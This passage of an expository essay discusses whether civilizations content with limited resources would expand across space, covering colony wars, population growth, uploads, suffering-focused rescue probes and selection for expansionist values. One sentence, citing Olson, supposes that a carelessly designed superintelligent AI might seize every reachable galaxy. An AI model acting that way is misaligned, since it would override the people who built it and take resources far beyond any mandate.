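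In a 2018 article for Nautilus, Torres applies similar reasoning to the settlement of other stars. Settlers would evolve, redesign their bodies and minds, and develop their own cultures, until they could hardly understand one another. They would then face what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. If one society builds defences, its neighbours can't be sure that it isn't preparing to attack, so they arm themselves too. This can lead to war even if everyone wants peace. A peaceful civilization could easily trigger such an arms race by surrounding its home with armed outposts.

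Torres doubts that a government could keep the peace over such distances. A message to Gliese 581 d, a relatively close planet, takes about 20 years, and police travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take 80. Threats of retaliation might not work either, because the victim of an attack could have billions of suspects. Each society would then have a reason to strike first.

The philosopher John Danaher replies in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) that isolation should make war less likely. Societies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight over, and he asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. He also objects to drastic precautions against merely possible threats, since people who reason that way are the most likely to strike first. His objection also applies to a civilization that claims galaxies because it can't rule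 out a future enemy. In the model, the case for expanding depends entirely on q, which nobody knows how to estimate reliably.

Torres assumes that no other civilization can colonize the universe. If so, there are no alien rivals to guard against, and new colonies can easily add more risk than they remove. Ćirković replies that we can't count on being alone. If Torres is right about war in space, then a humanity that stayed on Earth would be an easy target for any aliens who expanded. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether aliens are a greater danger than our own descendants would be after settling space.

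Ćirković also thinks Torres overestimates the danger from descendants. Human aggression comes from natural selection, and minds that people design needn't inherit it. He expects people to modify themselves in very different ways even if nobody leaves Earth, where they would be much closer to their enemies. If he is right, only the extra danger from living far apart should count toward r. But societies without aggressive instincts could still fight if their goals conflicted.

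Small risks from individual colonies can add up to a large one. If 100 million solar systems each had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of starting an unstoppable catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 10% in a century and 63% in a thousand years. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* uses this kind of argument to conclude that a very capable system of government must be in place before anyone travels to other stars.

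The essay's examples include vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light. Ćirković dismisses this as pure speculation. If it were possible, it would also make distant aliens more dangerous. A buffer would be useless against it, and the only protection would be to stop everyone within range from causing it.

Founders could reduce the danger from their colonies by giving every colony the same goals before launch. Sandberg and colleagues think decisions made at that stage could last even after colonies lose contact, especially if the decisions are partly self-enforcing. For example, each colony's machines might be unable to build a new probe until other machines had checked that its goals were unchanged. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that people may want to work out what should be true for all their descendants before they are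 too dispersed to coordinate.

Shared goals change the calculation because the colonies would no longer fail independently. Suppose 17,000 separately governed colonies each have a one-in-100-million chance of turning hostile. Then r is about 170 in a million, and expanding isn't worth it. If they all faithfully follow one design that has a one-in-100,000 chance of being flawed, r is only 10 in a million, and expanding is worth it. But a flaw in the design could turn every colony hostile at once, which is a strong reason to test it for a long time. A civilization that can wait millions of years for a slightly faster ship can probably wait for the testing too.

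One reply in a discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that distance offers some protection. Probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light would eventually move out of each other's reach, so no single disaster could destroy them all. This would reassure a total utilitarian more than a civilization that cares only about its home, because the survival of distant descendants would not make that home any safer.

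Fixing goals in advance also takes choices away from the people who will live in the colonies. Ćirković considers suppressing personal freedom, including the freedom to become different, comparable to personal extinction or worse. A civilization that agreed with him might refuse to found societies with fixed goals, but it could still send uninhabited monitors with fixed instructions.

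## Population growth and the copying of minds

A civilization that sends out only monitors must still find room for its own members. Their total demand is the amount each person needs multiplied by the number of people, and satiable values cap only the amount per person. So a civilization that lets its population grow can go on wanting more even if every person in it has enough. This can happen without the total utilitarian belief that more happy people make the world better.

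*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) assumes that 75 gigajoules of energy per person per year is enough for a high-quality life. At that rate, the Sun gives off enough energy for 1.6 × 10^23 people, about 20 trillion times as many as are alive today. If the population grew by 1% a year, it would reach that number in about 3,100 years.

### Growth against expansion

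A population that filled one solar system and kept growing by 1% a year would need 10^11 systems, a whole galaxy, after another 2,500 years. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so nobody could have reached most of those systems by then.

Expansion eventually falls behind any fixed rate of population growth, because settled volume grows at most with the cube of time. If the frontier has moved outward at a constant speed for t years, the volume inside it grows by a fraction 3/t a year. That is 1% after 300 years, 0.1% after 3,000 years, and three parts per million after a million years. *Sustainability* (2007) gives a similar figure, a few parts per million a year, for growth that lasts a million years.

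Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when even the fastest possible expansion fails to keep up. If demand grows at a rate r, the radius of the settled sphere has to grow at r/3. The frontier of a sphere with radius X must then move at rX/3, which equals the speed of light, c, when

X = 3c/r.

At 1% growth this radius is 300 light years, and demand would reach it in about 4,400 years. Nachtrieb and Smith also consider growth of 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use. At that rate the radius is only 20 light years, and demand would reach it in about 240 years. They list several factors that could slow AI's growth long before then, such as the price of energy.

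Until the frontier reaches the speed of light, everyone can have as much as before. The table shows what happens afterwards at 1% growth, if the frontier keeps moving at that speed through evenly spread stars.

| Years after the frontier reaches light speed | Population | Settled space | Resources per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 87% |
| 500 | 150 | 19 | 13% |
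| 1,000 | 22,000 | 81 | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 490 million | 450 | 0.0001% |

If a population keeps growing, reducing what each person needs doesn't help for long. If everyone learned to live on half as much, population growth of 1% a year would cancel the saving in 70 years. By Bostrom's estimates in *Astronomical Waste*, turning everyone into software would cut the resources each person needs by a factor of 10^15, but the same growth would cancel that saving in about 3,500 years.

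Faster travel wouldn't solve the problem either. Even if all 2 × 10^21 systems in the reachable universe were available at once, the population would fill them about 4,900 years after it filled the first.

All this assumes growth by a steady percentage. Immortality alone does not cause such growth, although Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017) quotes Sagan and Newman's remark that a society of immortals must control its population more strictly than a society of mortals. If nobody dies and every couple has two children, each generation is as large as the last, so the population grows by the same number each time. With ten billion people in a generation and ten billion to a solar system, these immortals would need one more system every thirty years or so, and expansion could easily keep up. If every couple had three children, each generation would be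 50% larger than the last, and expansion would eventually fall behind whether or not anyone died.

### Minds that can copy themselves

Pregnancy and childhood limit how fast a human population can grow. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considered minds without those limits. He imagined modeling a brain's small units and their connections well enough for a computer to behave like a particular person, and called the result an upload. Anyone with the right hardware could copy an upload's state to a second machine, creating another adult who already knew the first one's job.

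Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, estimates that a population of uploads could double in days or less. Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, suggests that an economy run by such minds might double every few weeks. According to Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson gives his very detailed forecast less than one chance in a thousand of being completely accurate. But the problem for expansion depends only on copying being fast.

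Uploads might also need much less energy than people do. Hanson's 1994 article describes one with a body 7 millimetres tall that thinks about 260 times as fast as a human and runs on 16 watts. An allowance of 75 gigajoules a year is about 2,400 watts, or 150 times as much. But if the population doubled seven times, its energy use would grow 128-fold, which would offset most of that difference.

If there were eight billion of these uploads and their number doubled every month, they would need the Sun's whole output after a little over four years. By then, a ship that had left at the start and travelled at almost the speed of light would just be reaching the nearest star. Nobody could actually build computers and solar collectors that fast, since even Armstrong and Sandberg's self-copying machines take 31 years to dismantle Mercury. Uploads that could copy themselves freely would therefore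 run short of resources at home long before they could use those of other stars.

### Why contented minds might multiply

Many uploads might not want copies of themselves, but Hanson argues that a few willing ones would be enough. His example is a contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her, but will agree to a copy if the copy would find its life worth living. As long as contract lawyers earn more than the least she would be willing to live on, a new copy can borrow money to buy its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. She therefore keeps agreeing to copies until wages fall to that minimum. By then a large share of contract lawyers are copies of her, and many of the others have lost their jobs.

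Modest wants make this problem worse, because the less an upload needs, the further wages can fall before making another copy stops being profitable. The most easily satisfied minds may therefore become the most numerous.

Copies also inherit their original's values almost perfectly, so selection can work quickly. Hanson expects uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves to hold a shrinking share of wealth and population. Those who copy themselves recklessly become numerous at first but lose out later, because they spend on copies that don't earn enough. The most successful lineages earn the most over the long run and spend it on whatever earns more. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The next step in evolution?* (2010), Hanson predicts that investors may make trillions of copies of a few dozen people, who will accept long hours and wages close to subsistence.

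Copying increases final demand only if each copy wants something for itself. If a person who wants a comfortable life is copied a million times, each copy will want a comfortable life of its own. But if an AI that only wants to keep one city comfortable makes a million copies of itself, there is still only one city to look after, and the copies can shut down when they finish.

A single digital mind could also be harder to satisfy than a human. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom point out that it could buy faster hardware to fit more experience into each year. At low speeds, twice the hardware would give it almost twice as much experience, but further gains would take more and more resources as it approached the limits of the technology. Engineers might instead design minds that are very easy to satisfy, such as one that only wants there to be at least fourteen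 stars. But even these minds need computers to run on, so a growing number of them would need more and more resources.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that such a population's claims to public support would be "effectively insatiable". They consider a basic income paid equally to everyone, including digital minds. If the budget stayed the same and the population doubled every month, each payment would fall to about a thousandth of its original value in ten months. That might still be enough to run a digital mind, but no human could live on it.

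### Will populations keep growing?

Human birth rates are falling. The blog Centauri Dreams cites a 2022 United Nations report that projects the world's population will peak at a little over ten billion and start to decline as the century ends. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, calculate that at 2% growth a year, the rate of the early 1970s, a population that spread to make room for itself would have to expand at the speed of light by about the year 2500. At rates close to 1%, it would reach that point between 2900 and 3400, and if growth stops, population pressure never forces anyone to leave.

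Low birth rates may not last, because people who have more children leave more descendants. Bostrom points out that hardly anyone today tries to have as many children as possible. A man with that aim would donate to as many sperm banks as he could. Bostrom expects that if technology and society stopped changing, biological or cultural evolution would favour people who wanted more children or who rejected birth control. Bostrom (2009) writes that "Malthus would eventually be vindicated" in those conditions, referring to Thomas Malthus's prediction that population would outgrow the food supply.

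Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group whose families averaged nine children for a century. If all the children survived, such a group would keep growing as long as more than two in nine stayed and had equally large families. Even a very small group could eventually reverse a population decline. Suppose one person in a million belongs to a group that grows by 2% a year, while the rest of the population shrinks by 0.5% a year. After about 550 years, the group would make up half the population, and the total would be growing again.

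For this to happen, the group would have to keep its habits for about twenty generations while the world changed. We have no good evidence that any group would, and Hanson concedes that selection among ordinary humans is slow compared with economic change. A few decades of falling birth rates are equally weak evidence about the next few thousand years. Selection would be much stronger among uploads, which could go through twenty generations in a few weeks.

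Energy use might also level off. In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev calculated that if humanity's energy use grew 1% a year, it would equal the Sun's total output in 3,200 years and the output of 10^11 such stars in 5,800. He saw no reason to expect growth to slow substantially. Haqq-Misra and colleagues object that people develop technology to meet their needs, so we can't project energy use without asking what those needs will be.

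They built ten scenarios for the next thousand years by combining different political, economic, social and technological conditions and discarding contradictory combinations. Population and energy use end up stable in five of the scenarios, swing between growth and collapse in one, and are still growing in four. Only one scenario has growth close to Kardashev's 1%. In that scenario, an AI civilization spreads across the solar system and leaves Earth to humans, but still uses only about a billionth of the Sun's output.

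These scenarios show that a technological society could plausibly stop growing, but not how likely that is. Haqq-Misra and colleagues say that the number of scenarios of each kind does not indicate its probability. They also assume that each person always uses 75 gigajoules a year, so energy use can grow only if the population does. Slower growth would only delay reaching the same limits. At 0.12% a year, the lowest rate among the four growing societies, energy use would equal the Sun's output in about another 25,000 years, although Haqq-Misra and colleagues expect that society to collapse first.

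The argument that a civilization need not expand is strongest if its population stays fixed. Thirty billion people using 75 gigajoules each a year would need about 0.04% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Centauri Dreams quotes Kopparapu's conclusion, from a related study of solar panels, that civilizations with a very high standard of living may not feel compelled to expand all over the galaxy.

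### Limits on reproduction

If growth doesn't stop by itself, a civilization could restrict it. Shulman and Bostrom think human societies would do so if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or a government might issue a fixed number of permits. The permits can cap the population, whereas a bond only ensures that each new person has enough. Under a bond system, the population could keep growing as fast as its wealth did, and would still have a reason to acquire more stars.

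Hanson would rather tax uploads and their copies than forbid them, because copying increases total wealth and the tax could compensate those who lose out. He also doubts that a ban would last without a world government or strong international agreements, since some country would eventually allow uploads. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could control this kind of evolution. A state that restrained itself would fall behind neighbours that did not, and the same selection could operate among settlers in space.

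Settlers would need limits too. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) argues that life-support systems on ships and in space settlements can sustain only so many people, so births and arrivals would have to balance deaths and departures. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) discusses a civilization that allows exponential growth at its frontier but restricts it in the interior, wherever resources run short. This could work, but the frontier would have room for a shrinking share of the population. Once the settled sphere had a radius of 3,000 light years, even a frontier moving at the speed of light would add only 0.1% to its volume each year. Nearly everyone would live in the interior, under limits almost as strict as if the civilization had never expanded.

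The physicist Colin McInnes used the term "light cage" for the point at which expansion can no longer keep up with growth. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), he thought a civilization that reached it would either collapse or agree to stop growing. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), by Haqq-Misra and Baum, suggests that we see no aliens because rapid growth is unsustainable and slower-growing civilizations haven't had time to fill the galaxy. The 2011 paper on self-replicating probes argues that this explanation works only if almost every fast-growing civilization collapses before it starts settling other stars. That seems like a strong assumption, since a civilization could launch probes long before it ran out of room.

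If a civilization sets no limits on reproduction, expansion only delays scarcity. At 1% growth, using the whole reachable universe would delay it by less than 5,000 years. A civilization that limits reproduction may not need other stars for its people, but the limits have to apply to emigrants too. A few emigrants who wanted large families could restart the growth elsewhere, so even a civilization content with five solar systems might send monitors after them.

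## Limited goals that apply everywhere, such as ending suffering

A goal has an amount, which is how much the agent needs in any one place, and a scope, which is the set of places the goal covers. A civilization that sends monitors after its emigrants has a goal with a small amount and a wide scope, because it wants very little from each place they settle but wants it in all of them. Similarly, someone who wants no litter in her garden can finish in a morning, but if she wants no litter anywhere, she has to cover the whole planet, even though she needs no more from each square metre.

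The goal of ending all suffering applies everywhere. If S is the number of worlds where beings suffer, and each counts equally, the value of the universe is −S. The highest possible value is zero, which a lifeless universe already has. But ending suffering on the billionth world is worth as much as ending it on the first, so if suffering is common, an agent with this goal will be as eager to reach new worlds as a linear agent. We therefore can't predict from its values alone whether it would stay at home.

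An agent that cared only about ending suffering completely would behave differently. Most galaxies are already out of reach, so if anyone suffers there, this agent cannot succeed and would gain nothing by rescuing a billion other worlds. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) warns against treating the goal as all or nothing. He thinks we should reduce expected suffering as far as we can, even if some will always remain.

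### Why suffering might come first

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give "a foremost priority" to reducing suffering (Knutsson and Vinding, *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, 2024). Many people who hold such views also value happiness or knowledge. The philosopher David Pearce goes further than most. His interviewer in Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025) describes him as a lexical negative utilitarian, someone who gives reducing suffering absolute priority over creating happiness.

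The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) asks readers to imagine two planets, one empty and one with 1,000 miserable inhabitants. You can fly to the empty planet and create a million happy beings, or fly to the inhabited one and give the 1,000 the means to live happily. Many people would help the 1,000. A total utilitarian would create the million, unless the misery was about a thousand times as intense as the happiness.

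Someone who was neutral about making happy people would choose the same way, so this doesn't quite show that suffering is special. Another argument in the article is more relevant to cosmic expansion. Most people reject the repugnant conclusion, which suggests that they see less and less value in adding more happiness. But few people think that another victim of torture matters less because there are already so many. Someone with both attitudes has satiable values about good things and linear values about bad ones. They might see no reason to fill a galaxy with happy people, but would travel across it to end a great deal of misery.

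### The stages of a rescue

Pearce argues in HedWeb's *Objections* that if Earth has the only life within reach, or if life elsewhere is barely sentient, ending suffering here would fulfil our duty. Otherwise, he thinks utilitarians must help all the sentient beings they can reach. He calls this a cosmic rescue mission and suggests using self-replicating probes. The probes might take millions or tens of millions of years to cover one galaxy.

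The probes would first have to find beings that suffer. Pearce (2025), in *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, expects only AI to make such journeys, but he believes that digital computers can't have conscious minds. He therefore asks how machines without feelings could recognize feelings in others, and what the physical signature of suffering is. There is no agreed test for suffering even in insects on Earth, so probes might overlook suffering beings or interfere with creatures that feel nothing.

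Pearce describes two ways to intervene. "Retirement", which he considers politically unacceptable, would end the forms of life that suffer. "Reprogramming" would change their biology so they could live without suffering. His plan for Earth includes controlling fertility, turning predators into plant-eaters, spreading genetic changes through wild populations, and using AI to monitor every cubic metre of the living world. A probe would have to work out an equivalent plan for an alien biology that nobody had studied.

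The last task is to stop suffering from arising later. Animals appeared on Earth billions of years after the first microbes, so a planet with only microbes today could have suffering inhabitants in the distant future. The probes would have to leave a monitor there or sterilize the planet. Vinding argues that the world is too complex for anyone to be certain that suffering won't return, so someone would always have to keep watch.

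### How large the mission would be

The number of worlds that need help depends on how common suffering is. The table uses the earlier assumption of 10^11 solar systems in a galaxy and 2 × 10^21 in the reachable universe.

| Share of systems with suffering | Average number per galaxy | Number in the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 1 in 10^11 | 1 | 20 billion |
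| 1 in 10^16 | 1 in 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 10^22 | 1 in 10^11 | 0.2 |

The number of systems to search is the same in every row, unless telescopes can rule some out from a distance. Even in the last row, there is about an 18% chance that at least one world needs help. Launching probes takes so little energy that a rescuer would probably search anyway.

Pearce notes that life may start easily, since it appeared early on Earth, but that its origin might equally have taken a series of unlikely accidents. He is more confident that complex life, if it existed, would suffer, because pain and pleasure are an efficient way to guide an animal. We know of only one living planet, so we can't rule out any row of the table.

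But in any of these cases, the mission would need very little of the stars' energy. Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches Earth, so a rescue that used as much power as all the sunlight falling on an Earth-like planet would leave nearly all of its star's output unused. In an empty system, the probes would have nothing to do except perhaps keep watch. A total utilitarian would see the same system as a chance to create more happiness. Pearce contrasts his own aim with a "utilitronium shockwave", in which probes would convert all the matter they reached into whatever produces the most happiness.

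Uncertainty about how best to reduce suffering could make the mission much larger. Vinding suggests that, in the theoretical limit, minimizing suffering would require using everything in the universe to work out the best ways to reduce it. This holds only if more research keeps helping and does no harm. If computers can suffer, the rescuers should stop building them once they expect the next one to cause more suffering than it prevents. Pearce, who thinks digital computers feel nothing, would not have this reason to stop.

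### Whether expansion would make things worse

Many people who give priority to reducing suffering would prefer that nobody settled space. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimates a 70% chance that settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, or run simulations of evolution and war so detailed that the simulated beings suffered. Their computers might also depend on huge numbers of simple learning programs that felt something like pain.

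The 70% figure is only one person's judgement, but Tomasik also gives an argument based on energy. Planets catch so little of their stars' light that settlers who used all of the starlight could support far more minds than nature does. Suppose one system in a million has an inhabited planet like Earth, and settlers end all the suffering on those planets before using the full output of every star. They would have about 2 × 10^15 times as much energy as the inhabited planets receive. Total suffering would increase if more than one part in 2 × 10^15 of that energy went to minds that suffered as much per unit of energy as wild nature does.

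This is a strong argument against settlement, but it hardly applies to a mission that leaves the stars alone. Tomasik doubts that people would send one. Environmentalists would object to changing alien habitats, and others might not want to spend the energy unless they could mine the planets afterwards. The same probes could carry settlers' machines, so even a careful rescue might make settlement easier for someone else.

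Staying at home might also leave space to aliens who would cause even more suffering. Tomasik considers a case in which settlement with human values would cause half as much suffering as alien settlement. If people were sure to keep control, settling would be better whenever the chance of aliens coming later was above 50%. If there were a 50% chance of losing control, and the results would then be as bad as alien settlement, the threshold would rise to 75%. He finds it hard to be that confident about aliens. But the threshold depends heavily on his assumptions. If human settlement were only a tenth as bad as alien settlement, and the chance of losing control were 10%, the threshold would fall to 19%.

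Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that our descendants might discover suffering that nobody has yet recognized, and that the chance to relieve it could outweigh the harm they might do. Tomasik gives about a 10% chance that, on reflection, he would count many ordinary physical processes as suffering. In that case, probes and monitors might not be enough, because relieving the suffering could mean re-engineering matter everywhere. This would be a reason to expand only if our descendants could help and wanted to, and there is very little evidence about either.

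Waiting for wiser people to decide doesn't solve the problem. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that descendants good enough to refrain from harmful settlement would probably have settled space fairly well anyway, while cruel or indifferent ones wouldn't refrain. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* argues that we could never make the chance of terrible outcomes low enough. Vinding concludes that preventing suffering from multiplying beyond Earth would do far more good than abolishing it on Earth alone.

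Peppiatt's *The Case Against The Stars* argues that people shouldn't start irreversible settlement now. A rescue mission would be easier to call off, as long as its probes still obeyed orders. A probe travelling at 80% of the speed of light takes 125 million years to reach a galaxy 100 million light years away, while a radio signal takes 100 million. The founders could therefore change their minds up to 25 million years after launch.

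Pearce answers calls for delay by saying that we don't wait to understand every consequence before saving a drowning child. But rescuers who will travel for millions of years have time to prepare. If an alien world faces another billion years of suffering, a thousand-year delay means failing to prevent only another millionth of it. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than about one in a million. Creatures that died during the delay would get no help, but neither would those that died while the probes were on their way.

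### Untouched worlds and living worlds

Someone might instead want to protect every untouched world from settlers, including their own descendants. This would apply even to settlers who threatened nobody, unlike a ban on rival probes imposed for self-defence.

Guards could do this without using many stars. Suppose settlers need 31 years to become established in a new system, the time Armstrong and Sandberg's machines take to dismantle Mercury. Guards based ten light years away would hear of the settlers' arrival after ten years, and their own machines, travelling at 80% of the speed of light, would get there 12.5 years later. A sphere ten light years in radius holds about 17 systems, so the guards would need one base for every dozen or so systems. The rest could stay untouched. If the settlers arrived with a large force, the guards might need to use some stars to stop them.

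Biocentrists, who think life is valuable in itself, might want life on every planet that can support it. *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* (Institute for Futures Studies) explains that sending microbes to lifeless planets is a duty on this view. But the microbes could evolve into beings that suffer. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) concludes that seeding planets might be extremely good or extremely bad, depending on what we take into account.

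Small probes would also be enough for seeding planets with life. Yet someone who wanted to seed a planet, someone who wanted to leave it alone and someone who wanted to prevent suffering there could come into conflict, even though none of them wanted to use its star.

### Promises and laws

A civilization that promises never to torture anyone is only limiting its own conduct, so it can easily keep the promise without visiting other galaxies. Founding colonies would only create more chances to break it. A promise that nobody will be tortured anywhere is much harder to keep, because it also covers the conduct of strangers.

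The forum user jordanstone, in *jordanstone's quick takes*, doubts that any government could stop everyone in a galaxy from creating digital minds that suffer. Even if each colony were very unlikely to create them, the risks would add up across thousands of colonies. News of a violation might also take thousands of years to arrive, so each star system would need a local monitor that could act without waiting for orders.

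That monitor could be small in an empty system, but in one where people used all of their star's energy for computing, it would have to inspect an enormous number of programs and be strong enough to shut some of them down. Unless the founders had built the law into the colony's machines, enforcing it might take a large share of the star's output.

### A catalogue of the universe

A civilization might also want to record every solar system it could reach. At a trillion bits per system and a million carbon atoms per bit, the whole catalogue would fit in a lump of carbon about three kilometres across. Probes could collect the information while using the stars only to launch the next probes.

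A complete catalogue could exist only in scattered parts, because the expansion of space would keep most reports from ever getting home. Even at the speed of light, a probe could visit a galaxy and report back only if that galaxy is now within half the distance to the edge of the reachable universe. About an eighth of the reachable galaxies, or 2.5 billion, are that close.

The catalogue is a limited goal only if each entry can be finished. A civilization that wanted to record everything that ever happened would have to keep adding to the catalogue. If it also wanted to know what might have evolved on each planet, it could run the simulations Tomasik fears and would then have a use for every star that could power them.

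## Which values end up controlling the most space

A civilization that wants only a little from each galaxy leaves almost everything there for someone else to take. The values most civilizations hold could therefore be very different from the values of those that control most of the resources. Suppose there are 1,000 civilizations, and 999 of them are content with five solar systems each, while the last one wants as many as it can get. If nobody stops it, it will get all but about 5,000 of the 2 × 10^21 systems in the reachable universe.

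### One launch is enough

The same thing can happen inside a single civilization. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, by the physicist S. Jay Olson (2020), points out that a civilization stays home only if everyone in it agrees to, because a single decision to launch one fast self-replicating probe is enough to start expansion. As with the risk from independent colonies, small chances add up. If each of a million groups independently has a one-in-a-million chance of launching, the chance that nobody launches is 37%. With ten million groups, it is 0.005%.

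A group might be as small as one person. If ten billion people shared the Sun's output equally and the launchers already existed, one person could send one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-braked probes with less than two days of their share. A civilization with the power humanity controls today would need all of it for about five years to send the same probe. Slower probes take far less energy. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) considers a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light, whose kinetic energy equals about four seconds of humanity's power. It would need about ten million years to cross the Milky Way, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

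To stop expanding, a civilization that has filled its galaxy would have to restrain the inhabitants of about 10^11 solar systems. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, argues that even a very mild wish to go further, in any one of those systems, would be enough to continue the expansion. If each system's inhabitants decide independently, the chance of a launch from each system could be at most about seven in a trillion for there to be an even chance that none launches. The argument is weaker for a civilization with five solar systems, which has far fewer to restrain, and for one whose inhabitants all share the same goals, since their choices are then not independent.

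Contented people could also start an expansion by accident. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, imagines that most alien species are monks who have given up worldly gain. If one of them carelessly designed a superintelligent AI, the AI might still take every galaxy it could reach.

### What a race rewards

When several groups expand, competition may favour some values over others. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who have different values, act independently and can claim a solar system only by getting there first. After enough generations, the settlers at the front are those whose ancestors travelled at the highest speed they could sustain.

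Suppose each settlement launches N probes and, on average, one in every A arrives and founds a new settlement. Each settlement then founds an average of N/A new ones. If N/A were above 1 at the front, some settlers could pull ahead by leaving sooner or flying further, accepting heavier losses without dying out. Everyone else would have to match them or fall behind. The front therefore ends up moving at the speed where N/A is exactly 1. At that speed, if a settlement launches a trillion probes, only one of them, on average, founds another settlement.

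Settlers in this position would give up almost anything for tougher probes. Suppose the danger per light year is constant and destroys all but one probe in a trillion over the whole trip. If engineers halve that danger, one in a million gets through, so sending a million of the tougher probes yields as many survivors on average as sending a trillion plain ones.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. The leaders use whatever supports rapid growth and move on. Those who fall behind but keep their ancestors' values hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting society. Capturing most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile for them. So the winners could reach the most space and still leave most of its energy unused. A slower wave of settlers could then live on what they left. At 79% of the leaders' speed,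 it would cover about half as much volume.

This selection needs many short journeys, with a chance at each stop for the most reckless settlers to get ahead. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight to their target galaxies, which leaves few generations for selection to act on. Sandberg also finds that high speed needn't use up much of the universe. Giving probes 100 million times the kinetic energy they have at 87% of the speed of light would take the resources of a region only 464 times as wide as the slower launch needs. If one solar system can supply the slower launch, 100 million systems, or a thousandth of a galaxy, can supply the faster one. The exception is a race in which everyone has reached the highest practical speed. Rivals might then launch extra probes for more chances to win, and there is no limit to the resources they could use this way.

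### Selection within and between civilizations

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a forum post, argues that values which favour expansion will be over-represented among those who control the most resources. It distinguishes competition between groups inside one civilization from competition between civilizations. Competition inside a civilization probably matters more, because it has more opportunity to select for expansionist values, but it stops if the civilization fixes its values early and permanently. A civilization that fixed modest wants in this way would keep them but hold very little territory. If it did not fix them, expansionist groups might eventually take over even its home.

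Nobody knows how strong either effect is. One commenter on the post guesses that competition within civilizations is a fairly weak force and competition between them is an extremely weak one, since the people trying to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more expansionist than average. The post's author replies that we shouldn't expect to see much selection before anyone starts racing for space.

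Civilizations that expand may not differ much in speed. Olson expects them all to run into nearly the same practical limit, because launching gets so much harder close to the speed of light. An early start then matters more, and a civilization that waits until it sees rivals will usually be too late to claim much space. Suppose a civilization starts expanding as soon as it sees another doing so three billion light years away, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. By Olson's formulas, if both travel at half the speed of light, the latecomer gets about 35% of the volume it could have had to itself. At 80% of the speed of light it gets only 13%, because the other civilization has come most of the way by the time light from its expansion arrives.

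Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a race to colonize space need not favor settlers with empty goals. He compared settlers who want to fill space with rich, happy lives to settlers who only want to spread. The first group can behave exactly like the second until they have claimed the last reachable galaxy, and only then start using their resources for good lives. Their probes would have to carry slightly longer instructions. If that slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. In an endless universe, even that difference in speed would eventually decide the race, but the reachable universe is too small for it to matter. Their goals would not have to drift either, since a probe can carry several copies of its instructions and correct any errors.

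*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* takes this seriously but considers it quite open to challenge. One commenter suggests it could fail if the most advanced technology required, say, running programs that suffer. A civilization that refused to run them would then fall behind one that didn't care.

Shulman's argument gives much less reason to expect satiable values to control much space. Settlers who want happy lives everywhere must race or lose most of what they want. Unless it has reason to fear the others, a civilization content with five solar systems loses nothing when they take the rest, so it has no motive to race, even though it could keep up. If Shulman is right, competition mainly favors agents who want more, almost regardless of what they want it for.

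### What could stop the expanders

According to *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), the kinds of settlers that prevail depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Plants and animals coordinate only locally and otherwise compete. A singleton could coordinate more widely by forbidding launches and enforcing the ban, but it would have to succeed for a very long time. If it had a 99.9% chance of preventing every launch in a given century, it would more likely than not fail at least once within 70,000 years. For an even chance of lasting a billion years without a failure, the risk of failure would have to be about seven in 100 million per century.

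Offenders are hard to catch afterwards. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a 1998 mailing-list exchange, Hanson argues that the resources needed to overtake settlers who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead, because the front already moves as fast as anyone can sustain. His correspondent, Wei Dai, accepts that the enforcers would have to be other settlers in the same area. If so, a singleton could police expansion only by expanding too. A ban at home also does nothing about a civilization that arises in another galaxy, so stopping expansion everywhere would require either a successful singleton in every civilization or one singleton that reaches all the others first.

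Strong defences might let a civilization content with five solar systems keep them, but they wouldn't stop expansionist civilizations from taking the rest.

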